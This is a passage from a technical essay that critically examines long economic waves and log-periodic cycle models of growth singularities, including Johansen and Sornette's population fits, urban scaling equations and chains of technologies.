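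Korotayev and Tsirel worked with growth rates, which removes the need to choose a trend but doesn't make it easier to tell a cycle from the slow drift common in economic data. The economist Clive Granger showed in 1966 that the spectra of economic series typically fall smoothly from long cycles to short ones, with no clear peaks. Such a series contains swings of every length, and a 50-year swing may stand out only because the record is too short to show longer ones. Silverberg would take a peak seriously only if it rose about tenfold above its surroundings and remained after the trend was removed in the usual ways. Korotayev and Tsirel allowed for drift in their significance test, but in their original series the Kondratieff peak barely rises above the background.

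Whether researchers find long waves also depends on their method. In 1992 Rainer Metz reported long waves in the output of eight European countries, but he later withdrew the result. Metz, Bismans and Damaso write in *Méthodes de recherche sur les fluctuations longues* that the answer "depends mainly on the statistical methods used". *Do Kondratieff waves exist?* (Metz, 2011) uses British output per head from 1830 to 2006 to illustrate how outliers and breaks in the trend affect the search for long waves.

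Evidence on inventions doesn't support a regular period either. Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tested lists of major innovations and found that the innovations cluster, even after allowing for their rising number, but that the clusters come at random intervals.

Defenders have answered several of these points. Hecht reanalysed Kondratieff's data with models that estimate the trend and cycles together, without a moving average. The cycles he found average about 49 years across 16 series, but range from 38.5 to 60. Cycles in prices and bonds last 55 to 59 years, while those in English coal, iron and lead output per head last only 40 to 43. The production series matter more for a model of technology, and they do not show a 50-year wave. Most of the series also cover only two or three cycles, and the French price series covers only 57 years.

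In another reply, Korotayev and colleagues argue that developing countries now generate the wave, while in rich countries a steady decline in growth hides it. That could explain why studies of rich countries find no wave. But their data for developing countries start around 1960 and cover only about one wave, which is not enough to show that the wave repeats.

The waves in prices disappeared after the Second World War. Korotayev and Grinin report that the waves reappear if prices are measured in gold or, for the period since the early 1970s, in oil. Changing the unit after a pattern has failed makes the pattern much easier to find, so this result adds little to the case for the waves.

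Modis uses physical quantities instead of prices. A 56-year sine wave accounts for 39 per cent of the variation in American energy use around its trend, and for 51 per cent in world energy use per head. But he also finds similar waves in hurricanes, sunspots and the share of women among Nobel laureates, which suggests that 56-year waves are rather easy to find with his method. Modis calls all the confidence levels "poor by scientific standards".

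Some supporters of long waves do not require a regular period. *Cliometrics of Economic Cycles in France* argues that spectral analysis assumes a regularity that economic cycles need not have, and so can neither prove nor refute their existence. This argument defends the idea of long waves but gives up the constant Ω that a fixed-period model needs. Korotayev and Tsirel suggest that the period may have fallen to about 45 years since the Second World War, and Modis sees signs that the energy wave has become shorter and weaker.

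## Adding cycles that shorten as the singularity nears

Some defenders of the idea that economic growth comes in waves suspect that the waves are getting shorter, which a constant Ω cannot describe. Log-periodic cycles shorten by the same factor each time, so they speed up as the trend approaches a singularity. The idea comes from physics. According to *Predictability of catastrophic events*, researchers came across such cycles in the acoustic emissions of a pressure tank for the Ariane rocket. Johansen and Sornette later used them to date a singularity in world population to about 2052.

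### A power law with a complex exponent

The trend x = B·τ^z has an ordinary real number as its exponent. Now let the exponent be z + iω, where i is the square root of −1. Euler's formula, e^(iθ) = cos θ + i·sin θ, gives

τ^(z+iω) = τ^z·e^(iω·ln τ) = τ^z·[cos(ω·ln τ) + i·sin(ω·ln τ)].

The real part is τ^z·cos(ω·ln τ), which is a power law multiplied by a cycle in ln τ. *Forecasting extreme events in collective dynamics* takes the same step. On its own this term would be negative half the time, so it has to be a modest addition to the plain power law:

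x = B·τ^z·[1 + ε·cos(ω·ln τ + φ)].

The reason for allowing complex exponents at all is a condition on how x grows. Sornette (1998), in *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions*, starts from a quantity that always grows by the same factor μ when the time left shrinks by a factor λ:

x(τ) = μ·x(λτ).

Trying x = τ^α turns this into 1 = μ·λ^α. The only real solution is α = −ln μ/ln λ, the exponent of a plain power law. But 1 also equals e^(2πin) for any whole number n, so there are infinitely many complex solutions:

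α = −ln μ/ln λ + i·2πn/ln λ.

With n = 1, the imaginary part is ω = 2π/ln λ, so λ = exp(2π/ω). Larger values of n add faster cycles, which change the shape of each swing. *Imprints of log-periodicity in thermoacoustic systems close to lean blowout* (2022) gives the general form, a power law multiplied by any periodic function of the logarithm. Sornette calculates that the amplitudes of the faster cycles usually shrink exponentially with n, which is why most people fit a single cosine.

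### Discrete scale invariance

A log-periodic curve keeps its shape only when τ shrinks by a whole-number power of λ, a property physicists call discrete scale invariance. A plain power law has continuous scale invariance because it keeps its shape when τ shrinks by any factor.

Sornette's example of discrete scale invariance is the Cantor set, which is made by removing the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Magnifying the set by a factor of 3 reproduces the original pattern, but magnifying it by 1.5 does not. He compares continuous scale invariance to a fluid, which looks the same after a shift of any distance, and discrete scale invariance to a crystal, which looks the same only after a shift by a whole number of its repeating units. For log-periodic growth, the repeating unit has length ln λ on the logarithmic time axis.

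A preferred ratio needs a cause. In turbulence, for example, an unstable eddy may typically break into two or three smaller eddies rather than ten or twenty. Sornette adds that such a cascade has to start from some largest or smallest scale. Without one, no cycle will appear in practice, even if the equations allow complex exponents.

Johansen and Sornette do not identify such a cascade in human history. They point to log-periodic cycles in breaking materials, black-hole formation and stock-market bubbles, and argue that complex exponents should be common in complex systems. That is a reason to look for the cycles in population or technology, but it doesn't explain why λ should have a particular value.

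### An example with ω = 6.3

When ω is 6.3, ln λ is 2π/6.3, or 0.997, and λ is 2.71. A peak 1,000 years before t_c leads to these later peaks:

| Years before t_c | Years until the next peak |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 631 |
| 369 | 233 |
| 136 | 86 |
| 50 | 32 |
| 19 | 12 |
| 7 | 4 |

Few of the infinitely many peaks before t_c could ever appear in a record. The seventh peak after the one at 1,000 years comes only about 11 months before t_c, and any rounding-off would blur the last peaks.

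In calendar time, each cycle's downswing also lasts longer than its upswing. The trough after the first peak comes 607 years before t_c, so the first downswing lasts 393 years and the upswing that follows lasts 238.

Cycles can help to locate t_c. Sornette argues that a fit to part of an oscillating curve is much better constrained than a fit to a simple power law, because the turns have to fall in the right places. Three successive peaks at t₁, t₂ and t₃ are enough:

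λ = (t₂ − t₁)/(t₃ − t₂)
t_c = t₃ + (t₃ − t₂)/(λ − 1).

Peaks in 1050, 1681 and 1914 give λ = 2.71 and t_c = 2050. Dating the last peak to 1934 instead lowers λ to 2.49 and moves t_c to 2103, so the method's accuracy depends on how accurately the most recent turns are dated.

Adding a log-periodic cycle never removes or moves the singularity. The ratio of x to its trend stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so both become infinite on the same date. This follows from how the cycle is built, since its timing depends on t_c.

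### When growth never reverses

Let θ stand for ω·ln τ + φ. Because τ falls as time passes, dx/dt = −dx/dτ, and differentiating the formula for x gives

dx/dt = −z·B·τ^(z−1)·[1 + ε·cos θ − ε·(ω/z)·sin θ].

For a trend that rises to infinity, z is negative and the part before the bracket is positive. It is the speed at which the trend itself grows. The two cyclical terms together swing between plus and minus ε·√(1 + (ω/z)²), so x never falls if

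ε·√(1 + (ω/z)²) < 1.

Johansen and Sornette's best fit to world population has B ≈ 1,624, a cyclical coefficient with an absolute value of about 127, z ≈ −1.4 and ω ≈ 6.3. The relative amplitude is therefore 127/1,624, or 0.078, and ω/z is −4.5. The left-hand side is then 0.078 × 4.61, or about 0.36, so growth never reverses, but its speed varies between 64 and 136 per cent of the trend's. A cycle that moves the level by only 8 per cent can make growth, relative to the trend, twice as fast at one point in the cycle as at another.

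With these values of z and ω, x falls during part of each cycle if ε exceeds 0.22. For a hyperbola with the same ω, the limit is 0.16.

The condition for a decline does not depend on time, so a log-periodic cycle causes a decline either in every cycle or in none, unlike a fixed-period cycle in the level. The fitted population curve therefore cannot reproduce the early periods of decline that Johansen and Sornette mention. Their data include no estimates between the years 0 and 1000, so declines in that millennium could not affect the fit.

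### The fits to world population

Johansen and Sornette first fitted a power law with an added constant, x = A + B·τ^z, to 18 United Nations population estimates for the years 0 to 1998. The fit gave t_c ≈ 2078 and z ≈ −1.9, with a typical error of 111 million people.

Adding the cycle gave two solutions. The better one has t_c ≈ 2056 and a typical error of 0.030 billion, almost four times smaller than without the cycle. The other has t_c ≈ 2079, z ≈ −1.7 and ω ≈ 6.9. Johansen and Sornette concluded that the oscillating formula describes the data better, but acknowledged that this does not prove it correct.

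Redrawing these curves from the printed constants requires care. The better solution is printed with A ≈ 0, which puts the population in year 0 at about 40 million, although the estimate at the time was 300 million. A is probably a few hundred million, rounded to zero because the unit is a billion. The other solution is printed with the same B and C as the first, which would mean only 1.2 billion people in 1998, so those two values look like a copying error. An A of a few hundred million also steepens the fitted exponent, because the power law then has to fit a smaller early population. The −1.4 here is therefore not directly comparable with the exponent near −1 in the 1960 fit.

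Johansen and Sornette tested how stable the result was by fitting the oscillating formula to the original record and seven altered versions. They removed up to three points from either end, and in one case added the estimate that population would reach 6 billion in October 1999.

| Period | Points | t_c | z | ω | Years from last point to t_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1998 | 18 | 2056 | −1.39 | 6.3 | 58 |
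| 1000–1998 | 17 | 2053 | −1.35 | 6.2 | 55 |
| 1250–1998 | 16 | 2059 | −1.45 | 6.5 | 61 |
| 1500–1998 | 15 | 2058 | −1.43 | 6.5 | 60 |
| 0–1999 | 19 | 2062 | −1.46 | 6.5 | 62 |
| 0–1990 | 17 | 2043 | −1.24 | 5.8 | 53 |
| 0–1980 | 16 | 2043 | −1.25 | 5.5 | 63 |
| 0–1970 | 15 | 2034 | −1.20 | 4.9 | 64 |

The published range of 2052 ± 10 covers the first seven results, from 2043 to 2062. It leaves out the record that ends in 1970, which Johansen and Sornette call a significant discrepancy, and the solution at 2079. The ± 10 is the spread of seven fits to largely the same numbers, not a confidence interval.

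Removing early points hardly changes t_c, the fitted date of the singularity, but removing late points changes it a lot. A fit made in 1970 would have put the singularity 64 years ahead, and one made in late 1999 would have put it 62 years ahead. The predicted date moved 28 years later in those three decades, nearly as much as the time that had passed. This happens when growth has begun to fall behind a singular curve and each new fit has to account for the slowdown.

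The slowdown may also explain part of the improvement in fit. Population growth peaked around 1970, and a plain power law cannot slow down, but a curve with a cycle can bend at the end of the record. The cycle adds three constants (C, ω and φ) to the plain curve's four, which is a lot for 18 points that contain about 3.6 cycles. Johansen and Sornette note that estimates for past centuries come from statistical regression models, so the 18 points are smoother than independent measurements would be.

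The second test divides the residuals by the fitted amplitude and looks for a regular cycle in ln τ. All eight records show a peak at an ω between 5.1 and 6.1, close to the fitted values. But the test is not an independent check, because it takes the trend and t_c from the same fit that produced those values. Random scatter around a trend can also produce similar peaks.

### What the logarithms of output and stock prices imply

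Johansen and Sornette also studied world output and six stock indices, and here they fitted the power law to the logarithm of each series. They wanted to reduce the effect of inflation and to treat equal percentage changes alike. The choice makes the claimed growth far more extreme. If z is −1, then

ln x = B/τ, so x = exp(B/τ).

Each time τ halves, a hyperbola doubles. On this curve the logarithm doubles instead, so x is squared. An index that starts at 100 reaches 10,000 when half the remaining time has passed, and 100 million when half of what was left has passed too. Differentiating gives the growth law

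dx/dt = x·(ln x)²/B,

the equation with the squared logarithm, and not dx/dt = a·x².

With t_c fixed at 2050, the exponents for the six indices range from −0.77 to −1.25. Johansen and Sornette compare them with the −1 that Kremer's model predicts for population and output, but their exponents describe the logarithms of stock prices, while Kremer's describes output itself. In his model output is proportional to 1/τ, so its logarithm rises only as −ln τ, much more slowly than 1/τ. Exponents near −1 for the logarithms of stock prices therefore don't support his model.

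These exponents also depend on the units. If an index rises from 100 to 10,000 while τ halves, its logarithm doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, and z is −1. If the same index is quoted in hundredths of a point, its logarithm rises from 9.2 to 13.8, and z is about −0.58. Stock indices have arbitrary starting values, so a shared exponent means little unless the fit includes a constant A to absorb the difference. With this constant and a free t_c, the fits gave z ≈ −0.27 and t_c ≈ 2068 for the Dow Jones index, and z ≈ −1.3 and t_c ≈ 2067 for the S&P index. Johansen and Sornette found the other stock indices too noisy for a free t_c, and they tested world output only with dates fixed in advance. The agreement between world output and the population date is therefore weaker evidence than a separate estimate would be.

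### The Dow Jones fit

The simple log-periodic formula did not improve the fits to stock indices much. For the Dow, Johansen and Sornette therefore used a second-order version in which ω can drift:

ln I = A + B·τ^β/√(1 + u)·[1 + C·cos(ω·ln τ + (Δω/2β)·ln(1 + u) − φ)], with u = (τ/T)^(2β).

I is the index, β is the trend exponent, T is the time before t_c around which the drift takes place, and Δω is the size of the drift. The data were about 2,500 monthly values from 1790 to 1999. The Dow began in 1896, so the earlier values are a reconstruction.

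Many combinations of constants fit almost equally well. Johansen and Sornette kept only those with β between 0.2 and 0.7, ω between 4.5 and 9, and T between a third of the whole period and roughly all of it. The limits on β and ω came from earlier work on stock-market crashes. Five fits qualified:

| t_c | β | ω | T (years) | Typical error in ln I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2053 | 0.39 | 6.5 | 171 | 0.23582 |
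| 2046 | 0.36 | 5.3 | 240 | 0.23584 |
| 2067 | 0.42 | 6.8 | 122 | 0.23644 |
| 2009 | 0.61 | 5.5 | 188 | 0.27459 |
| 2007 | 0.62 | 4.8 | 206 | 0.27461 |

They chose 2053, which has the smallest error and constants near the middle of the allowed ranges. The errors for 2053 and 2046 differ by less than a hundredth of one per cent, which is too little to favour either date. The improvement over a plain power law is much smaller than for population. With five extra constants, the typical error falls from 0.307 to 0.236, or from about 36 per cent of the index to 27 per cent.

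Since β is positive, the index stays finite at t_c and only its growth rate becomes infinite. The fitted A is 25.1, which puts the Dow at e^25.1, or about 80 billion, in 2053. The Dow was near 11,000 at the beginning of 2000.

Johansen and Sornette regard the match between ω ≈ 6.5 here and 6.3 for population as support for a common pattern. The drift term undermines this. The actual log-frequency at any time is the rate at which the phase changes with ln τ:

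ω + Δω·u/(1 + u).

The fitted Δω is −58. The formula gives a frequency of about −27 in 1790, when u is 1.4, and about −10 in 2000, when u is 0.4. The minus sign only reverses the direction of the phase. The frequency is never close to 6.5 in size anywhere in the data. The fitted cycle lasts about 60 years in 1790, 45 in 1900 and 33 in 2000, and its last three peaks fall around 1925, 1964 and 1999. An ω of 6.5 would shorten each cycle by a factor of 2.6, but these cycles shorten by only about a tenth. The fitted Dow cycle looks more like a slowly shortening Kondratieff wave than like the cycle in the population fit.

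### Dating economic crises

A log-periodic cycle can also be fitted to dates alone. The astrophysicist Laurent Nottale, the palaeontologist Jean Chaline and the economist Pierre Grou did this for the main economic crises of Western civilisation. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008) gives their formula,

T_n = T_c + (T_0 − T_c)·g^(−n),

where T_n is the date of the nth crisis, T_c is the critical time and g is the scaling ratio λ. Panov's formula for his biospheric revolutions has the same form.

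In a closing note, Johansen and Sornette list the 14 crises, each dated by the median of its crisis period: the Neolithic (6500 BC), Egypt (3000 and 900 BC), Greece (100 BC), Rome (400), Byzantium (800), the Arab expansion (1100), southern Europe (1400), the Netherlands (1650), Britain (1775, 1830, 1880 and 1935) and the United States (1975). The fit gave λ = 1.32 ± 0.018 and t_c = 2080 ± 30, with a reported probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that chance would produce so good a match.

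That probability is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because dates in chronological order will closely follow many smooth curves, as the milestone lists did. The fit must also leave about three places in the sequence empty, and being able to do so makes a good fit easier to find. Between the first crisis and the last, the time left before 2080 shrinks from 8,580 years to 105, a factor of 82. That takes about 16 steps of 1.32, but 14 consecutive crises make only 13. The likeliest gaps are on either side of 3000 BC, where the time left shrinks by a factor of about 1.7 from one listed crisis to the next, close to 1.32 squared.

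The gaps between recent crises barely shorten. From 1775 onwards they are 55, 50, 55 and 40 years, whereas λ = 1.32 and t_c = 2080 would give 74, 56, 42 and 32. A fixed 50-year cycle, which has no critical time, describes these five crises better.

The formula from the 1996 study put the next crisis in 1997–2000. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* counts the market crashes of 1998 and 2000 as support and predicts further crises for 2015–2020 and 2030–2035. The 2020 recession falls at the edge of the 2015–2020 period, but the 2008 financial crisis, the worst since the 1930s, came about midway between the 1997–2000 and 2015–2020 periods.

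Johansen and Sornette found it striking that t_c was compatible with their own 2052 ± 10, and the ranges overlap between 2050 and 2062. But the cycles differ. A λ of 1.32 means an ω of about 22.6, more than three times the value for population. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* gives a reason why the ratios need not agree. If a compiler includes twice as many events, λ falls to its square root, while t_c should stay the same. λ for a list of dates therefore partly measures how selective the compiler was, so the closeness of Panov's 2.67 to the population ratio of 2.7 may be a coincidence.

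### Hawkins's mindsteps

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins applied a similar formula to changes in how people understood the cosmos, which he called "mindsteps". Sandberg quotes his equation:

M_n = −30,629 + 98,048·(1/4 + 1/4² + … + 1/4^n).

Each gap is a quarter of the one before, so λ is 4. The sum in brackets approaches 1/3, and the dates converge on 2053. Matthews, in *May Day Magic*, gives the dates from Hawkins's book, which make it possible to check the equation:

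| Mindstep | Date in the book | Date from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 BC | about 30,600 BC |
| 1 | 3000 BC | about 6100 BC |
| 2 | AD 150 | AD 11 |
| 3 | 1543 | 1543 |
| 4 | 1926 | 1926 |
| 5 | – | 2021 |
| 6 | – | 2045 |
| 7 | – | 2051 |

The equation matches the last two dates exactly but misses the invention of the second age, in 3000 BC, by some 3,100 years. Successive gaps between the book's own dates shrink by factors of 10.2, 2.3 and 3.6, which show no sign of a constant ratio. The last three dates alone would put the limit at 2071. With three adjustable constants and only five dates, the series was almost certain to converge somewhere, and its agreement with Johansen and Sornette's 2052 carries almost no weight as evidence.

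## Models in which growth produces its own cycles

A log-periodic formula assumes a cycle, but in other models growth produces one, for example when a population outgrows what its land can feed or when engineers run out of ways to improve a machine. The equations of these models determine whether the cycles shorten and whether they end in a singularity.

| Cause of the cycle | Length of successive cycles | Is there a singularity? |
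|---|---|---|
| Accelerating growth overshoots a fixed carrying capacity | shrinks, but more slowly than in a log-periodic cycle | yes, in the growth rate |
| A city needs a new innovation each time growth outruns its resources | shrinks as the city grows | often, at a later date |
| Each technology reaches its ceiling and a better one replaces it | depends on how fast replacements arrive | only if the lengths shrink fast enough |
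| Small improvements use up the openings left by a breakthrough | follows no fixed rule | not from this cause alone |
| A population expands its own carrying capacity after a delay | constant | not if its members compete |

### Overshooting a carrying capacity

Suppose that growth feeds on itself but meets resistance whenever population strays from its carrying capacity K. Sornette and Ide (2001), in *Theory of self-similar oscillatory finite-time singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, turned this idea into two equations. With s = ln(p/K), the logarithm of population p relative to K, and g for the growth rate, they are

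ds/dt = g
dg/dt = g·|g|^(m−1) − γ·s·|s|^(n−1).

The term with m is the accelerating feedback, with units chosen so that its coefficient is 1. Under the basic growth equation, dg/dt is proportional to g², which corresponds to m = 2. The term with γ pulls population back towards K. If n is above 1, the pull is weak near K and strong far from it. For n = 3, doubling s makes the pull eight times as strong.

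The pull acts on the growth rate, so a population that reaches K from below is still growing and overshoots. The growth rate then falls below zero, and the population drops back through K and undershoots. In the ordinary logistic equation, by contrast, growth stops at K. The same equations that produce the overshoot can describe a stock price, with trend-following investors supplying the feedback and value investors supplying the pull.

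Without the feedback, the swings would repeat for ever at the same size. Ide and Sornette measure that size by an energy,

H = γ·|s|^(n+1)/(n+1) + g²/2,

and the feedback makes H grow at the rate |g|^(m+1). This is never negative, so a plot of g against s spirals outwards.

Sornette and Ide plot one trajectory with n = 3, m = 2.5 and γ = 10. The table describes this trajectory, with the last trough and final height calculated from their equations.

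| Time | s | Population relative to K | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | −0.02 | 0.98 | swings of about 9 per cent, with a cycle of 27 time units |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.65 | last peak |
| 2.0 | −0.79 | 0.45 | last trough |
| 2.67 | 1.06 | 2.9 | growth rate becomes infinite |

After the last trough the population passes K too fast for the pull to turn it round. The final run takes only 0.7 time units, after more than 500 units of oscillation. (Sornette and Ide print a final s of 0.77. The trajectory reaches that height about 0.002 time units before the singularity, so their simulation probably stopped slightly early.)

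### Why the population stays finite and the turns run out

Close to t_c the feedback dominates, and the second equation reduces to dg/dt = g^m. As in the simpler model without a pull, g then becomes infinite, but for m above 2 its rise comes too late to make s infinite. With m = 2.5, g is (1.5τ)^(−2/3) and s is s_c − 2.29·τ^(1/3), where τ is the time left and s_c is the final value of s. A thousandth of a time unit before t_c, the growth rate is about 76, yet s rises by only another 0.23, a 26 per cent increase in population.

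A finite s also keeps the pull finite while the feedback becomes infinite. The pull therefore loses its influence near t_c, and the oscillation stops after a finite number of turns.

The same equations determine how fast the cycles shorten during the spiral. For n = 3 and m = 2.5, let A be the largest s in a cycle. Larger swings are faster, and the length of a cycle is proportional to 1/A. The energy H is proportional to A⁴ and the largest g to A², so H grows at a rate proportional to (A²)^3.5, or A⁷. Since dH/dt is also proportional to A³·dA/dt, it follows that

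dA/dt ∝ A⁴, so A ∝ (t* − t)^(−1/3).

The cycle length, 1/A, therefore shrinks in proportion to the cube root of the time left before t*. With γ = 10, the length is about 3.4·(t* − t)^(1/3). In a log-periodic cycle, the length would shrink in direct proportion to the time left.

| Time left before t* | Cycle length in the oscillator | Log-periodic cycle that starts at the same length |
|---|---|---|
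| 500 | 27 | 27 |
| 62.5 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 0.4 |

When about 6 time units remain before the singularity, one more cycle would take all the time left. The cube-root law gives roughly 28 cycles in the last 500 time units, whereas a log-periodic cycle would repeat infinitely many times.

For other exponents, the cycle length varies as (t* − t) to the power (n−1)/[(n+1)(m−1)]. The cycles are exactly log-periodic only if this power is 1. When m is above 2, the power is always below 1, and it approaches 1 only as n goes to infinity and m falls to 2.

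The date t* is when the swings would become infinite if the spiral continued, and Ide and Sornette call it a "ghost" critical time. The date of the real singularity also depends on the final run. Ide and Sornette tried to recover t* by fitting different stretches of a noise-free simulation and got dates from 0.39 to 3.57. That spread is small compared with the thousands of time units they simulated, but it is longer than the interval between the last peak and the singularity in the example. Someone who dates a singularity by extrapolating shortening cycles could therefore be wrong by more than a full swing, even with perfect data.

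When the feedback has m between 1 and 2, both the growth rate and s become infinite instead. In a simulation with m = 1.3 and n = 3, the turns were roughly evenly spaced in ln τ, as in a log-periodic cycle. But the swings in s also grew without limit, which for a population means alternating between enormous booms and near-extinction. Sornette and Ide consider m above 2 the realistic case.

The oscillator has two weaknesses as a model of history. During the spiral the population swings around a fixed K, with no upward trend, but world population has risen more than twentyfold in two thousand years. The equations are also symmetrical between growth and decline, so as many starting points lead to an infinitely fast collapse as to an infinitely fast boom. Neither paper fits the equations to population data. The papers show that overshooting can produce accelerating cycles before a singularity,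 which gives some reason to look for them, but they don't explain the cycles fitted to world population.

### Innovations that reset a city's growth

Cities offer a mechanism that does include a rising trend. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) compared cities of different sizes and found that many quantities vary as a power of population, Y = Y₀·N^β.

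| Quantity | β | Country |
|---|---|---|
| New patents | 1.27 | United States |
| Serious crimes | 1.16 | United States |
| Total wages | 1.12 | United States |
| Household water use | 1.01 | China |
| Length of electrical cables | 0.87 | Germany |
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | United States |

A city twice as large produces 21 per cent more patents per head (β = 1.27) and has 15 per cent fewer petrol stations per head (β = 0.77). Bettencourt and colleagues attribute exponents above 1 to social contact and those below 1 to savings from shared infrastructure.

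They then assume that a city spends its resources Y on upkeep, at a cost of R per resident, and on growth, at a cost of E per new resident. This gives

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N.

It is the basic growth equation with δ = β − 1 and a deduction for upkeep. If β is below 1, the city levels off. If β is above 1 and the city is large enough to cover its upkeep, its population becomes infinite after

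T = −E/[(β−1)·R] · ln[1 − (R/Y₀)·N^(1−β)]

years, where N is the starting population. For a large city, this is close to E·N^(1−β)/[(β−1)·Y₀]. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate T at about 50 years for a city of a million.

Real resources run out before the critical time, and the paper argues that the city must innovate or face stagnation and collapse. Each major innovation starts a new cycle with new constants and a new critical time. Because the time to the singularity, T, gets shorter as the population, N, grows, each innovation has to come after a shorter interval than the last. In New York City's record, the paper finds successive bursts of faster-than-exponential growth separated by brief slowdowns. The lengths of the bursts fit β = 1.09.

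In this equation, a reset postpones the singularity only if it slows growth for a while, as the slowdowns in New York do. Population doesn't jump when an innovation arrives, so if Y₀, E and R also stayed the same, the city would continue along its old curve to its old critical time. An innovation that only made people more productive would raise Y₀ and bring the critical time closer.

### When the resets pile up

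Suppose that the population grows tenfold in each cycle, that β = 1.2, and that the constants have similar values at the start of every cycle. The length of a cycle is then proportional to N^(−0.2), and each cycle lasts 10^(−0.2) = 0.63 times as long as the one before. If the first lasts 100 years, the next ones last 63, 40, 25 and 16. Infinitely many cycles fit into

100/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 271 years.

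These cycles are exactly log-periodic, with a scaling ratio of λ = 1.58. The populations at which they begin lie on the curve N ∝ (271 − t)^(−5), which has the same exponent as the trend of the city equation without upkeep or resets. The resets therefore postpone the singularity without changing the shape of the long-run curve. With New York's β of 1.09, each cycle would last 0.81 times as long as the one before, and the singularity would come after 534 years.

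The population figures become absurd well before the limit. A city of one million would have 100 billion residents after five cycles, or 244 years.

The assumptions about successive cycles determine whether the resets accumulate. In every case in the table, β = 1.2 and the first cycle lasts 100 years.

| Assumption | Cycle lengths in years | Later singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Population grows tenfold each time | 100, 63, 40, 25, … | yes, after 271 years |
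| Population grows by the same number of people each time | 100, 87, 80, 76, … | no |
| Tenfold growth, but no cycle can last less than 10 years | 100, 63, 40, 25, 16, 10, 10, … | no |
| Tenfold growth, and the cost E of adding a resident rises 58 per cent at each reset | 100, 100, 100, … | no |

*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) concludes that the cycle lengths have an infinite sum whenever β is between 1 and 2, so a civilisation could in theory keep innovating for ever. This is correct if each cycle adds the same number of people, in which case population grows only as t^1.25 in the long run, more slowly than any exponential. But if each cycle multiplies the population by the same factor, the sum is finite for every β above 1.

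Wong and Bartlett argue that a civilisation will "burn out" earlier, when the time between necessary innovations becomes shorter than the time needed to make one. If an innovation took 20 years in the tenfold example, the city would fail in its fifth cycle, which begins after 228 years and lasts 16. They conjecture that the argument also applies to the whole world, which they treat as one city connected by the internet.

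### Does the urban equation describe real cities?

The equation predicts that larger cities grow faster, but later data support this only in part. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite data for 99 countries from 1975 to 2025 and census data for the United States from 1850 to 2020. Cities of more than a million people grew 7.3 per cent faster than the national average in less urbanised countries, and at the average rate in more urbanised ones. In South Korea and the United States, large cities went from faster-than-average to average growth as the country urbanised. Dirk Helbing co-wrote both this paper and the 2007 one.

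Musso and colleagues define a city by its continuous built-up area, which can leave out fast-growing suburbs and understate the growth of large cities. They report that defining cities by commuting area instead doesn't substantially change the result. Migration may also hide the effect of resources on growth, since cities draw people from the countryside and from one another. Even so, the fading growth advantage of large cities is hard to reconcile with an equation in which size keeps raising the growth rate.

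The exponents can also vary. *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum* finds that extending a city's boundary to include thinly populated outskirts often brings exponents that were below 1 closer to 1. It also reports that studies following cities over time often find a shift from savings of scale to growth that uses more resources. Bettencourt and colleagues measured their exponents by comparing different cities at one date, but their growth equation applies them to a single city as it expands, so its β is wrong if the exponents for one city over time are different.

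The treatment of costs is another weak point. Bettencourt and colleagues report that housing costs rise with city size about as fast as wealth does. If upkeep per resident and the cost of adding a resident both rise as N^(β−1), the powers of N cancel and dN/dt is proportional to N, which gives exponential growth with no singularity. The case for a singularity therefore requires both a high β for wages or patents and a cost of growth that rises more slowly than wealth.

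### Chains of technologies

Successive technologies can produce a similar sequence of surges without any city. Each technology follows a logistic curve up to its ceiling, and then a better technology replaces it. Growth slows at each replacement, and the long-run curve, or envelope, joins the successive ceilings.

Sandberg reports that the chains of logistic curves found by Meyer and Vallee in 1975 probably had a hyperbolic envelope. Meyer and Vallee did not believe infinite growth was possible, so they expected the hyperbola to end in either "soft regulation" or a catastrophe. Kurzweil describes the same succession of technologies, but says each replacement allows exponential growth to continue. Hanson's growth modes form a related chain of exponentials.

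The timing of the replacements determines which envelope appears. In this example each ceiling is ten times as high as the one before:

| Years each technology lasts | Envelope |
|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100, … | exponential |
| 100, 50, 33, 25, … | roughly double-exponential, with no singularity |
| 100, 50, 25, 12.5, … | singular after 200 years, with trend exponent −3.3 |
| 100, 10, 1, 0.1, … | hyperbolic, singular after 111 years |

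For a true hyperbola, a technology that is ten times better must complete its growth in a tenth of the time. Logistic curves alone don't explain this speedup, which would have to come from feedback, such as better tools that help engineers develop the next technology faster. A record of only two or three replacements can't reliably distinguish these envelopes, because the second and third rows begin with the same two numbers.

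Olsson's *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?* gives an economic reason for the handovers. Most innovation is incremental, and inventors make new ideas by combining existing ones. If three existing ideas are the corners of a triangle, their combinations can fill the triangle but not extend beyond it. As the triangle fills up, profits and income growth fall towards zero. Drastic innovation, which produces ideas outside the triangle, is costly and risky, so it pays only when the easier opportunities are nearly exhausted. A breakthrough then makes incremental work profitable again.

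In this mechanism, breakthroughs happen during slumps, and Olsson reports some empirical support for that link. The cycles need not be regular in length, so the weak evidence for a 50-year Kondratieff wave doesn't count against the mechanism. The cycles would shorten if a growing number of inventors filled each new territory faster. But Olsson's model also depends on scientific discoveries that arrive from outside the economy. If these came at a steady pace, they would limit how often breakthroughs could occur, and the cycles could not become infinitely frequent by a finite date.

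### A carrying capacity that responds late

A delay can produce surges even when nothing else in the model changes. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, assume that a population creates part of its own carrying capacity, for instance by clearing land, but that the benefit arrives only after a delay D. Their equation for a population whose members compete is

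dx/dt = x − x²/[a + b·x(t − D)].

Here a is the capacity that nature provides and b is the capacity that each member adds. One unit of time is the time an uncrowded population takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7).

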